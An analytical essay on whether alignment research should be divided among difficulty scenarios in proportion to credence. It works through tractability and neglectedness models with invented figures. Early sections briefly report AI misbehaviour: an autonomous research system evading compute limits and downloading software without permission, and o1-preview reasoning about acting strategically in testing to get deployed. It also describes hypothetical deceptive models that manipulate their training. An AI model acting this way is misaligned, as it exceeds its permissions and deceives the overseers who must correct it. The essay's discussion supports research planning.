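# Why tractability and marginal returns can justify departing from credence-weighted allocation of alignment research

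## Difficulty scenarios and the rule of dividing effort by credence

Alignment research aims to build AI systems that try to do what people want, and to keep that true as the systems become more capable. This is narrower than making AI safe in general, because it concerns the prior question of whether a system has the intended goal at all. A well-aligned system can still help a criminal, and a company under competitive pressure can knowingly hand decisions to a system that pursues a crude target. Researchers mostly classify those problems under misuse and governance.

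It is uncertain whether a modern AI system will have the goals its developers intended, because they do not write its goals into it. They train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it towards outputs that score well. The network may have learned the intended goal, or another goal that happened to earn the same score during training. The 2024 essay *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes a mild case. A system built to carry out research on its own tried to get round limits on its computing time and to download software libraries without permission, because its objective rewarded completed research and included no constraint on resources. It made no effort to hide this, and its overseers noticed. Developers can usually patch failures of this kind.

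Nobody knows whether such methods will carry over to systems that understand their own training and can plan around it. The same essay reports no consensus, partly because the evidence is indirect. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, told OpenAI's o1-preview model to put one goal above everything else. The model reasoned that it should choose a particular strategy during testing so that it would qualify for deployment and could then pursue the goal. This shows that a model can reason this way, but it is weak evidence about what normal training produces, because the testers constructed the situation and left out many ordinary safeguards.

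Difficulty also depends on choices that developers have yet to make: what kind of system they build, what they need it to do, and how much feedback they can give it. It depends, too, on how many attempts they get. *AGI Ruin*, a widely read pessimistic essay, allows that science might solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but argues that developers have to succeed on the first try that matters. Optimists answer that developers can fail at alignment many times, survive, and learn from each failure as bridge builders do.

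Credences about alignment difficulty change with evidence. One old worry was that a network trained purely to predict text would become an agent with goals of its own. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports that its author's probability for that threat fell from 5–10% to 1–5% after substantial scaling produced predictors but no such agents. However, the author had never expected most of the difficulty to come from that threat, and still considers alignment hard and unsolved.

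### Ten levels of difficulty

A difficulty scenario is a hypothesis about how hard it is to align advanced AI. People in the field often call it a "world", as in "if we live in a hard world". Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described the possibilities as a spectrum, with informal markers ranging from building a working steam engine to settling P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, turned the spectrum into a scale. Each level corresponds to a technique that would suffice to align transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change the world's overall situation.

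| Level | What suffices | World |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special: systems follow the commonsense reading of their instructions | Easy |
| 2 | Training on human feedback, done diligently | Easy |
| 3 | Human feedback supplemented by AI-generated feedback | Easy |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI tools that help people supervise work they could not check unaided | Intermediate |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants help to improve | Intermediate |
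| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the system's internal processes | Intermediate |
| 7 | Contained experiments on potentially catastrophic systems | Intermediate |
| 8 | Theoretical understanding, worked out in advance | Hard |
| 9 | A new paradigm in place of deep learning | Hard |
| 10 | Nothing: alignment is impossible in principle | Hard |

A technique may be "sufficient" if it can align a system that can itself reduce the danger from other AI, for instance by improving cyberdefence or doing alignment research, even if it would not work on systems of unlimited intelligence. People who disagree about difficulty often disagree about how powerful that system would need to be.

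In an easy world, ordinary training methods suffice, perhaps with small improvements. Constitutional AI is a research agenda (a line of research with its own problem, methods and assumptions about difficulty) suited to such a world. Its premise is that human feedback is too sparse and unclear to cover every edge case, so an AI model fills the gaps with simulated human judgements. Work in an easy world resembles high-stakes debugging, and the larger dangers are misuse, recklessness and badly chosen objectives. In 2023, Martin placed the techniques then used on leading models between difficulty levels 2 and 3, and described substantial research under way on levels 4 to 6.

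The first big break in the scale comes after level 3. Beyond it, a system that earns perfect scores from human judges has probably learned to produce what the judges approve of rather than to pursue the intended goal. In this intermediate world, alignment fails by default, but sustained work with foreseeable methods can succeed. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* illustrates it with an imaginary assistant that answers truthfully whenever lying would be to its disadvantage. When asked whether a new economic policy will raise or lower the budget deficit, a question no human expert can check, it gives the false answer its overseer would like to hear. Scalable oversight aims to solve this problem by giving overseers the means to judge answers they could not judge alone. At level 6, a system behaves well for years in the service of a hidden long-term goal, so even superhuman checking of its behaviour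 may find nothing. At level 7, it manipulates its own training to protect that goal.

The second break follows level 7. Martin takes it from Nate Soares, who used the term "sharp left turn" for the point past which a system's abilities grow suddenly and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. In a hard world, current empirical methods fail on highly capable systems, and researchers need new fundamental understanding. Experiments on weaker models are misleading because fixes that work on those models fail on their successors, and there may be only one chance to get alignment right. Researchers therefore look for methods that do not depend on experimental results. *My research methodology* describes solving the problem "in the worst case" as looking for training algorithms that are still competitive with ordinary ones, and for which nobody can tell a plausible story ending in a system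 that strategically deceives people and resists correction.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) pursues an agenda in this spirit. It wants a mathematical way to describe the algorithms inside a model during training, flag deception, and train against those flags. The plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and continue training until a robust estimate is acceptably low. The agenda fits the top of the scale imperfectly, because training against signs of deception inside a model belongs to level 6, and in the hardest worlds no form of feedback is enough. It still counts as a hard-world agenda because it relies on theory that should hold whatever networks turn out to learn.

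Two features of the scale matter for allocating researchers. It is ordinal, so the step from 7 to 8 may be far larger than the step from 2 to 3. Each level also indicates which technique would be enough, but not how long it would take to develop. Martin allows that inspecting a model's internals (level 6) could be easier to achieve than scalable oversight (level 4). Level 10 differs from the other hard levels because no alignment research succeeds there, so the useful work is to establish that fact and persuade people to stop building.

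### The credence-weighted rule

Someone unsure how hard alignment will be can assign a probability, or credence, to each difficulty scenario. One proposed rule is to divide researchers among the scenarios in proportion to these credences. Under this rule, someone who gives 75% to alignment being hard, 20% to its being easy and 5% to its being solved by default would want 75% of the field's research effort to go into worst-case alignment. People can also apply the rule to other properties of research plans, dividing their work according to how likely they think successful plans are to have each value of a property.

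Because "solved by default" has its own entry in the example, "easy" must include worlds where alignment still takes real work, some of which the ten-level scale would count as intermediate. Read literally, the rule also assigns five of every hundred researchers to prepare for a world where alignment is solved by default, and it is unclear what they would work on.

Applying the rule also requires choosing whose credences to use, and people in the field hold very different ones. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes four patterns. Many AI companies put most of their probability on the lower difficulty levels and some on the extreme ones. Many safety and evaluation organisations spread theirs more widely and towards higher levels. Advocates of a pause in AI development concentrate theirs on the highest levels, and some alignment researchers have distributions with two separate peaks. Each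 pattern implies a different ideal division of the same workforce, so a field that divided its effort to match one group's credences perfectly would look badly unbalanced to the other three.

The rule is appealing because it guards against neglecting the approach that turns out to be needed. Consider AI control, which designs safeguards for running a model that may be deceptive but is not yet superintelligent. Researchers who expect a hard world may think such safeguards doomed, while those who expect an easy one may think them overkill, so neither group will build them. If the real difficulty lies in between and these safeguards would have prevented disaster, nobody will have worked on them. It would also be foolish to have nobody looking for a worst-case solution if the world turns out to need one.

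The rule has significant exceptions. One depends on timelines, meaning the time left before very capable AI arrives. If decades remained, the field might put all its effort into worst-case alignment, because a solution that works in the worst case also works in milder ones. Hard scenarios would then get 100% of the effort, well above their 75% share under the rule. Personal fit can justify a shift toward easier scenarios. Some people can make progress on a problem that assumes alignment is fairly easy but would make none on the worst-case version, so moving them would lose their useful work and gain nothing. If most of the available researchers are like that, this exception applies more often than the rule.

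The time research takes is another reason not to divide effort by credence. Agendas for worst-case alignment will probably take too long to have a meaningful impact. The argument for staffing them therefore rests mainly on the possibility that a particular agenda would succeed, but only if people work on it from now until its results are needed. This is a much narrower condition than alignment being hard, so a person can hold 75% credence in a hard world and still think it quite unlikely that any known agenda would deliver in time there.

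All of these exceptions turn on what a researcher's work would accomplish, and a credence in a scenario does not measure that.

### Coverage, proportion and error

Discussions of how the field divides its effort tend to run three claims together:

- Every live scenario deserves some effort.
- The share of effort aimed at each scenario should equal the credence in it.
- A mismatch, meaning a difference between share and credence, shows that someone has made a mistake.

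The argument from foolishness supports the claim that every serious possibility should have someone working on it. Having nobody on a possibility looks indefensible if the work could do some good, but that doesn't show whether thirty researchers or seventy-five would be better. Suppose that, with the credences in the example, a field of a hundred people has thirty working on worst-case alignment and a team on every other serious possibility. The argument doesn't settle whether the thirty should become seventy-five, because that depends on marginal returns, that is, on what a thirty-first researcher would add and what the team losing that person would give up. Dividing effort by credence might still be best under particular conditions on those returns, but those conditions need their own argument.

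Coverage also does not imply that a mismatch between effort and credence is an error. That conclusion requires that proportionality is correct, that the observer's credences are right, and that timelines, fit and speed do not explain the gap. Even someone who accepts the proportionality rule could therefore find nothing wrong with a thinly staffed scenario. Conversely, if proportionality is false, a field whose shares of effort match its credences exactly may still be misallocated.

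In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares writes that his hope is undermined because "nobody seems to be working on the hard bits". Taken literally, this is a complaint about coverage, and if it is accurate, the case for moving researchers to the hard bits needs no theory of how to divide effort. It does need the belief that their work could succeed, and Soares is confident that humanity can solve technical problems of this difficulty. A reader who doubts this can agree that nobody is working on the hard bits and still not want to move anyone. If thirty people were already working on them, anyone arguing for more would have to explain why thirty is too few.

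Someone might assign a 75% probability to a world where alignment is hard, see that under a third of researchers are preparing for it, and still think the division is about right. What would have to be true for that mismatch to be rational?

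## Importance, tractability and neglectedness as parts of one marginal return

The mismatch would be rational if the next researcher could achieve more, in expectation, by preparing for some other scenario. To judge that, we need to estimate marginal returns. People who compare charitable causes have made such estimates for over a decade, and their method applies to difficulty scenarios if we add a factor for credence.

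The method splits the marginal return into importance, tractability and neglectedness, hence its usual abbreviation, ITN. According to the reference entry *ITN framework* (2022), Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt made it quantitative in late 2014 by defining each factor as a ratio:

- Importance is the value gained per share of the problem solved.
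- Tractability is the share of the problem solved per percentage increase in the effort spent on it.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in effort that one more unit represents.

When someone multiplies the three, the middle terms cancel:

(value gained ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra unit) = value gained ÷ extra unit of effort

Suppose fifty people work on a problem. Adding one more person increases the total effort by 2%. If each 1% increase in effort solves 0.1% of the problem, the newcomer solves 0.2% of it, and if a full solution is worth V, the newcomer's work is worth 0.002V. If five hundred people were already working on the problem, the same newcomer would increase effort by 0.2% and, at the same tractability, would add a tenth as much value.

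As Moorhouse (2024) points out in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, this identity is true by definition, so it holds whatever the relation between effort and results. It therefore can't help anyone decide where to work without an added assumption about how the factors behave. The usual assumption is that importance and tractability stay constant as effort grows. Progress then rises with the logarithm of effort, so each doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem.

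The product also gives only the value of the next unit of effort. In *In some cases, if a problem is harder humanity should invest more in it*, Wiblin (2017) imagines two people who disagree about a risk. One thinks each extra person now is extremely useful but the 101st would be redundant. The other thinks each extra person now is only a tenth as useful as the first person believes, but the 101st would be almost as useful as the first. The second person may want humanity to spend thousands of times more on the risk in total, yet see less reason for any one person to join today. How much total work a hard world deserves is therefore a separate question from where the next researcher should go.

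### Where credence enters

"Share of the problem solved" is an awkward measure for alignment, where most of the value may come only with a complete solution. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, deals with this by scoring a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. On that reading, tractability and neglectedness together give the extra chance of success from one more unit of effort, and the return in any one world is:

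credence in the world × value of success there × extra chance of success there

Credence multiplies the other factors because work that helps only in a hard world has no value if the world turns out to be easy. The same reasoning applies to a task that may be impossible. Cotton-Barratt's essay for the Global Priorities Project, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), assumes that the task is possible, as he explained when a reader jokingly asked how long he expected to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. If the probability that the task is possible is p, the value of working on it is p times what it would be if success were surely possible. When research would help in several worlds, its value includes a term for each of them.

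The credence-weighted rule accounts for importance but not for tractability or neglectedness. If the stakes are equal, additional work on a world with 75% credence has a lower return than the same work on a world with 20% credence whenever it raises the chance of success by less than about 27% as much.

Anyone using the formula must multiply its factors within each world before adding across worlds. Moorhouse illustrates this with two puzzles. One pays $1,000, but the chance of solving it within an hour is below 0.1%. The other pays $1, and almost anyone can solve it. A coin toss determines which puzzle goes into a box, and a player must decide whether to spend an hour on whatever is inside. The average prize is $500.50 and the average chance of success is about one half, which multiply to roughly $250. (The essay's figures are about ten times these, apparently because of a misplaced decimal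 point.) Yet the hour is worth less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the nearly impossible puzzle. Someone who multiplies the average importance of "alignment" by its average tractability can make the same mistake if the worlds where research matters most are also those where it is least likely to work.

### The chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty

The extra chance of success is the hardest factor to estimate because there is no record of past successes to extrapolate from. Cotton-Barratt designed his 2014 model for this situation. His examples are one-off problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to the nearest factor of ten, including nuclear fusion, the Goldbach conjecture and writing down a concrete description of human values. Supplying a laptop to every child is also hard, but people can estimate its cost fairly well, so it doesn't need this model.

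The model treats a problem's difficulty as a threshold, D. Putting in D units of effort solves the problem completely, and putting in any less achieves nothing. Since nobody knows D in advance, the chance of success from the researchers' point of view rises smoothly with effort, even though the problem is actually solved all at once when effort reaches D.

The next ingredient is a probability distribution for D. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for deep ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulty holds more than about 30% of the probability. He approximates that state of mind with a log-uniform distribution, which spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of D between a lower bound x and an upper bound y. Within those bounds, D is as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. The chance of success before total effort reaches z is the fraction of the logarithmic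 distance that z has covered:

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

If people have spent z units of effort without success, the remaining possible difficulties range from z to y. On the logarithmic scale, this range has length ln(y/z), and one more unit of effort covers a distance of about 1/z. The chance that this unit solves the problem is therefore about 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)).

That figure takes for granted that spending y would be enough. In his follow-up, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt lets the probability of success by y be p, which may be well below one. The result is:

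extra chance of success = k/z, where k = p ÷ ln(y/z)

The term 1/z is neglectedness, and k is tractability. Doubling the effort from z to 2z gives a chance of success of about 0.69k, whatever the value of z.

He then multiplies k by a further factor, θ, for cases where the distribution is badly wrong about the present position. His example is sending people to other stars. That may well be possible one day, so p need not be small, but θ is close to zero because no plausible amount of extra work would achieve it soon. For a perpetual motion machine, p is close to zero. A near-zero value of either factor leaves almost no tractability, but they are different judgements, and both come up for hard worlds. Doubt that theorists could ever find a solution lowers p, while the worry that worst-case agendas will take too long lowers θ.

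The 1/z term does not depend on choosing a log-uniform distribution. Someone who claims no knowledge of a problem's scale might instead use a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper bound on difficulty. Cotton-Barratt shows that the extra chance of success is then α/z, with a constant α in place of k. He prefers the bounded log-uniform distribution mainly because people find it easier to guess an upper limit on difficulty than to guess α.

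### Fusion, and problems with a deadline

Cotton-Barratt tries the model on fusion research. He supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that working fusion would bring benefits of $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's total. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so an extra dollar brings an expected benefit of:

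$1,000 billion × 0.5 ÷ ($5 billion × 4.6) ≈ $22

The $5 billion is annual spending, whereas z in the formula k/z is the total spent so far. Cotton-Barratt uses annual spending because he expects others to go on funding fusion, so an extra dollar mostly brings the solution forward. If the solution arrives in a year when the world spends R dollars, the extra dollar makes it arrive 1/R of a year sooner. He adds this up over all the years in which success might come, assuming that funding grows at a steady rate. The growth rate cancels out, which leaves today's annual spending in the denominator. In a field that grows by 5% a year, total spending to date may be twenty times annual spending, so confusing the two would be a large error. Cotton-Barratt thinks his simplifying assumptions will mostly introduce errors of no more than two- or threefold, and he treats the $22 as a reason to do a more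 careful calculation.

An alignment method may be worth very little if it arrives after the systems that needed it, whereas getting fusion a year late loses only a year of benefits. Moorhouse therefore takes "solving" a problem like alignment to mean solving it by a certain date, and asks how much effort the rest of the world will have spent by then. If that total is E, the chance of success in time is k × ln(E/z), and one more unit of effort adds k/E. Counting effort up to the deadline, instead of effort so far, often doesn't change the comparison between two worlds, because the ratio of their returns stays the same if effort in both grows by the same factor. It does matter if one world is about to receive far more attention than the other.

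Moorhouse mainly warns against replacing the distribution of possible difficulties with a single best guess. Suppose the world will spend 100 units on a problem by the deadline, a group of researchers could add 20, and the best guess for the difficulty is 110. If that guess were exactly right, the group's work would decide whether the problem is solved, so it would be worth the full value of a solution. But if the difficulty could lie anywhere from 10 to 10,000 on a log-uniform distribution, the extra 20 units raise the probability of success by ln(1.2) ÷ ln(1,000), or about 2.6 percentage points. That may still be an excellent use of the group's time. Moorhouse recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that one's own work probably won't decide the outcome and doing it anyway if the small increase in the odds is worth enough.

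### A hard and an intermediate world compared

We can apply the model to the mismatch with invented figures, which serve only to show how the factors trade off. In a hard world, 10,000 times the effort so far would bring a 10% chance of success. In an intermediate world, 100 times the effort so far would bring a 60% chance. People have put 10 researcher-years into methods for the hard world and 100 into methods for the intermediate one. Success is worth the same in both, and θ is one. The two worlds together have 95% of the credence, and other worlds have the remaining 5%.

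| | Hard world | Intermediate world | Hard ÷ intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success by the upper bound (p) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| Logarithmic distance to the upper bound, ln(y/z) | 9.2 | 4.6 | 2 |
| Tractability (k) | 0.011 | 0.13 | 0.083 |
| Researcher-years so far (z) | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Extra chance per researcher-year (k/z) | 0.0011 | 0.0013 | 0.83 |
| Credence | 0.75 | 0.20 | 3.75 |
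| Credence × extra chance | 0.00081 | 0.00026 | 3.1 |

The intermediate world is twelve times as tractable as the hard world, but it has already received ten times as much effort, which nearly cancels that advantage. An extra researcher-year spent on the hard world would therefore do almost as much good, if the world is hard, as one spent on the intermediate world would do if the world is intermediate. Since the hard world is about three times as likely, the next researcher should work on it. The credence-weighted rule gives the same answer, because the hard world has 75% of the credence across the two worlds but only 9% of the effort.

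That agreement is fragile, because reducing p in the hard world from 0.1 to 0.01 puts the intermediate world ahead by about three to one. Setting θ to 0.1 because theory will arrive late has the same effect, and equal past effort in the two worlds would too if k stayed the same. With p at 0.01, someone who has 75% credence in a hard world and sees 9% of the effort going there can still be right to send the next researcher to the intermediate world.

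The upper bound matters much less. If the estimate for the hard world was a hundred times too low, so that a 10% chance of success takes a million times the effort so far, the logarithm grows only from 9.2 to 13.8. Then k falls by a third, and the hard world is still ahead by about two to one. Cotton-Barratt considers this fortunate, since guesses about how much work an unsolved problem needs are the least reliable input. He thinks the logarithm can't easily change the answer by more than a factor of ten or so, provided that the problem is plausibly soluble and might turn out to be easy. The disagreement over hard worlds is then mostly about p and θ, because no logarithm reduces the effect of errors in them.

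### How much tractability can differ

A twelvefold gap in tractability is large by the standards of an influential argument in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022). Kwa objects when people concede that one cause is 300 times larger than another and then suggest that the larger cause might also be 100 times less tractable. Although 300-fold differences in scale are common, Kwa argues that a 100-fold difference in tractability is a strong claim that needs a specific reason.

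He measures tractability by the expected share of a problem that one doubling of effort would solve, and takes 10% as his baseline. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort. He thinks most soluble problems are easier than that. For example, he thinks a thousandfold increase in effort would give humanity well over a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but such opportunities are rare among problems that are also large and neglected. Most candidates therefore lie within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction, which is a hundredfold range. The scoring tables at 80,000 Hours allow for a ten-thousandfold range.

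On this measure, doubling effort in the table's intermediate world gives a 9% chance of success, very close to Kwa's baseline. In the hard world it gives 0.75%, slightly below the bottom of his range, so that case is already pessimistic by his standards. With p at 0.01, the chance is far outside his range. Someone who thinks hard-world research is that unpromising should be able to say which of Kwa's exceptions applies.

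One exception is a problem that may be impossible to solve. Physicists do not research teleportation because the laws of physics may forbid it. Another is a problem that nobody knows how to approach. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who recalled that his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, regardless of the prizes they might have won, because they had no way to begin. Even if teleportation is possible, a researcher might do best to study some branch of physics that could one day suggest an approach, and it probably won't.

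A comment under Kwa's essay applies this exception to alignment. It cites Rob Bensinger's summary of the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about AI: "we don't see a promising angle of attack on the core problem". People who hold this view can put very high credence on a hard world and still expect little from the next researcher there, at least until someone finds an approach. ARC's agenda is an approach, whatever its chances, so hard-world agendas need to be judged separately. Few researchers may work on hard worlds because nobody sees a promising approach, though there are other possible causes.

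The remaining exception is a problem whose returns are not logarithmic. Kwa's example is clearing a heap of rubbish from a backyard, where the tenth truckload removes as much as the first, so dividing by the effort already spent makes no sense. Here he recommends directly estimating how much of the problem each extra unit of effort solves.

Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the essay, agreed with it but stressed that logarithmic returns are "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting point for people who know nothing about a problem's structure, and that knowledge of the structure can override it. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on finding and distributing a vaccine. If returns were logarithmic, going from $1 million to $2 million would have done as much good as going from $100 billion to $200 billion. This was clearly wrong, because no sum near $2 million could deliver doses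 to billions of people. Early work may still be worth doing if it attracts later funding, but in this case far more money was obviously coming anyway.

His original essay describes two structures of this sort. A task may combine an unknown part with a predictable part that takes 1,000 units, so the first 1,000 units cannot bring success. Or people may know a slow, certain method that takes 100,000 units and be unsure only whether a quicker one exists, which puts much of the probability of success at 100,000 units. Alignment work could have either structure. If every workable form of scalable oversight takes years of routine engineering on top of a good idea, a small team's chance of success is lower than k/z implies, however neglected the work.

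People should be careful about setting θ to zero merely because no solution is close. An extra $100 will not produce a fusion reactor today, but Cotton-Barratt notes that this matters little because the money brings a later solution forward. If there is a deadline, the relevant θ is the one at the total effort accumulated by then. A theory with no chance of success this year might have a fair chance after ten years of work, to which this year's researcher would have contributed.

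### Errors in drawing the boundaries

*ITN 201* (2025), a post on the pitfalls of rough ITN calculations, collects many of the predictable ways such estimates go wrong. Its author trusts the method most for narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes, and less as problems become broader, more speculative or harder to imagine solving. Difficulty scenarios are speculative, but comparing them is in one way easier than comparing most causes. Successful alignment is worth roughly the same in each scenario, so the value of success, which is the largest and most contentious factor, can often be left out.

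A common mistake is to define a problem broadly when judging its importance and narrowly when counting the effort spent on it. *ITN 201* gives the example of improving decisions in institutions. Someone might credit the field with all the benefits of saner governments but count only the few people who use its name for their job. The same mistake is possible with a hard world. Suppose its 10 researcher-years count only people who describe themselves as worst-case theorists, but 40 more have gone into mathematics or interpretability that would contribute to the same solution. The true figure is then 50, and with the same upper bound on difficulty, the hard world's return drops from three times that of the intermediate world to about three quarters of it. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and lowers its estimate of solvability to compensate, which works equally well as long as nobody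 forgets the adjustment.

The count should also include future effort. *ITN 201* warns against treating a problem as neglected when it will soon draw much more investment, or when AI will probably automate the work early. This matters for the deadline version of the model, where the relevant total is all the effort people will have put in by the time the answer is needed.

Another error, which the post calls the "cause-stuffing pump", comes from misusing Kwa's hundredfold range. Suppose we plan to vaccinate 100 people, then redefine the problem to include 100,000 others whom a war has put out of reach. The problem is now about a thousand times as important, but its neglectedness hasn't changed. Anyone who assumes that tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100 will conclude that the next dollar does at least ten times as much good as before, although it will pay for the same vaccinations.

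The term "hard world" can cover both worlds where alignment is impossible in principle and worlds where it needs new theory, because the ten-level scale places them together. Suppose that 25 of the 75 percentage points of credence in hard worlds belong to the impossible case. An average chance of success, p, of 0.1 across all hard worlds then corresponds to 0.15 in the soluble ones. Either figure gives the correct return if it is multiplied by the matching credence, since 0.75 × 0.1 equals 0.5 × 0.15. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.15 overstates the return by half. Someone could easily make this mistake by taking the credence from a survey about difficulty and the chance of success from a researcher thinking about soluble problems.

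The value of success, V, also needs a clear scope. *ITN 201* expresses doubt that any amount of technical alignment research could reduce the danger from rogue AI to nearly zero. If that is right, V should be the value of having a working alignment method in a world that could still fail in other ways, which is less than the value of a safe future.

Even with consistent boundaries, a product of several guesses can be what the post calls "conclusion-laundering", where an author's existing opinion is presented as the result of a calculation. The post suggests changing the inputs together, as a person with a different worldview would, instead of one at a time. For example, someone more pessimistic than the person in the table, with 90% credence in a hard world and 8% in an intermediate one, will probably also think that hard-world research is less likely to work. They might say that a million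 times the effort so far would bring a 2% chance of success. With the other figures unchanged, the hard world's advantage shrinks from about 3:1 to 1.25:1, so the pessimist has a weaker case for assigning the next researcher to hard-world research, despite being more confident that alignment is hard.

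## How the shape of returns decides the best division

The best place for the next researcher may not be the best place for the fifty after that, because returns change as people move. To judge whether 75% credence in a hard world means that 75 out of 100 researchers should work on it, we need the whole return curve, which gives the chance of success for each amount of effort.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and each of them prepares for one world. The best division is the one that maximises the sum, over all worlds, of:

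credence × value of success × P(n)

Here n is the number of researchers preparing for a world, P(n) is that world's return curve, and the values of n across all worlds must add up to 100. As in the original example, the credences are 75% hard, 20% easy and 5% solved by default. Success is worth the same in every world unless the text says otherwise.

Take any proposed division and move one researcher from the easy world to the hard one. If the hard world gains more than the easy world loses, the original division was not the best. At the best division no such move helps, so this product must be equal in every world that has researchers:

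credence × value of success × slope of P(n)

If the best division gives a world no researchers, the first researcher there would add no more than that common figure. In the "solved by default" world, alignment succeeds whatever anyone does, so the slope is zero and nobody should work on it. The five researchers assigned to it under the credence-weighted rule move to the other two worlds, and the rule then divides the field between those worlds 79 to 21, in the ratio of 75 to 20.

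Whether 79 to 21 is also the best division depends on the curves.

### Logarithmic returns

If returns are logarithmic, the slope is tractability divided by n. The condition then requires credence × value × tractability ÷ n to be equal across worlds, so the best n is proportional to credence × value × tractability.

This is the credence-weighted rule with two extra factors. If value and tractability are the same in both worlds, the factors cancel and the 79 to 21 split is right. If the hard world is a tenth as tractable as the easy one, the ratio becomes 7.5 to 20 and the hard world's share falls to 27%. A tenfold difference is well within the range Kwa considers ordinary.

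The n in this formula is total effort, including past work. In the earlier comparison, the hard world had received 10 researcher-years and the intermediate world 100, and the next researcher belonged in the hard world, as the credence-weighted rule also implied. But with the same invented figures, the hard world's best share of total effort is only 24%, which it would reach after about 21 more researcher-years. The credence-weighted rule would add about 365. Two approaches can therefore place the next researcher in the same world and still differ greatly in how much effort they would shift there.

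For a single problem, logarithmic returns follow from a threshold of unknown difficulty. Cotton-Barratt argues that whole research fields tend to have them too, for a different reason. The argument considers a field with many separate problems whose difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude, where benefits are unrelated to difficulty and no single discovery dwarfs the rest. In such a field, solving all the problems that take around 100 units of work requires about ten times as much work as solving all those that take around 10, and gives roughly the same total benefit. Each doubling of resources therefore produces roughly the same progress.

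The result doesn't depend much on the order in which people tackle the problems. Cotton-Barratt modeled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with researchers working on all of them in parallel. The marginal return after 1,000 units of effort was about a quarter of what it was after 200, close to the fifth that logarithmic returns would give.

Cotton-Barratt calls this the law of logarithmic returns, using "law" in the loose sense of Moore's law. It predicts that progress will be linear if resources grow exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found that pattern in 1978 when he counted first-rate scientific discoveries. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also grown roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially, though there may be other reasons for that. Cotton-Barratt expects the law to fail near the beginning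 and end of a field. It also may not describe a hard world whose solution depends on one great discovery, and he recommends returning to the model of a single problem in that case.

Cotton-Barratt's work also contains the nearest thing to a general defence of the credence-weighted rule. He conjectures that if people know the benefit of solving each problem in a field but nothing about how difficult any of them is, they should work on all the problems in parallel, with resources in proportion to the benefits. This is the credence-weighted rule if we treat credence in a world as the expected benefit of solving alignment there. He leaves it as a conjecture because he saw no easy way to analyse it.

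Even if the conjecture is true, its main condition, ignorance about how difficult each problem is, fits difficulty scenarios poorly. Someone who labels one world hard and another easy can still be quite ignorant about difficulty within each world, but they can't be totally ignorant of how difficulty differs between the two.

### Curves that flatten more slowly or more quickly

Logarithmic curves belong to a larger family, called isoelastic, in which the slope falls in proportion to n raised to the power −η. A higher η means that returns diminish faster, and η = 1 gives the logarithmic curve. With equal value and tractability, the condition for the best division becomes:

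hard researchers ÷ easy researchers = (0.75 ÷ 0.20)^(1/η)

| η | Curve | Hard world's researchers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Flattens slowly | 97 |
| 0.5 | Square root | 93 |
| 1 | Logarithmic | 79 |
| 2 | Flattens quickly | 66 |

The likelier world should get more than its proportional share when returns diminish slowly, because crowding then reduces marginal returns only slightly, and less than that share when returns diminish quickly. The proportional rule is correct only at η = 1, even though the two worlds are equally tractable in every row.

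People use other values in practice. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Open Philanthropy modelled the returns to GiveWell's spending with η = 0.375 in 2021, although Open Philanthropy usually treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields and square-root returns in young ones. The study measured returns by how the number of first-rate contributors rose with the total number of contributors, which may be a poor proxy for progress. But research for hard worlds is young, and if its returns follow a square root, the table's 93 is a better guide than 79.

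As η approaches zero, the curve approaches a straight line, where the hundredth researcher adds as much as the first. The better option should then get everyone. Suppose each researcher adds the same amount, a, to the chance of success if their world is the real one. Assigning all 100 to the hard world produces an expected gain of 75a, compared with about 63a for a 79–21 split. If researchers in the hard world achieve less than about 27% as much as those in the easy world, all 100 should work on the easy world instead.

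Psychologists call the corresponding mistake probability matching. If a lamp lights up at random, red 75% of the time and green 25% of the time, a person who guesses red every time is right 75% of the time. A person who guesses red on three quarters of the trials and green on the rest is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Matching does worse because each green guess swaps a 75% chance of being right for a 25% chance, even though covering both colours feels prudent.

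Dividing researchers by credence is the same mistake only if returns are linear. A correct guess is worth the same however many came before it, but research teams usually run out of their best ideas. Diminishing returns therefore justify hedging in this calculation. The possibility of being wrong about which world is real doesn't justify it by itself, because the credences already include that possibility.

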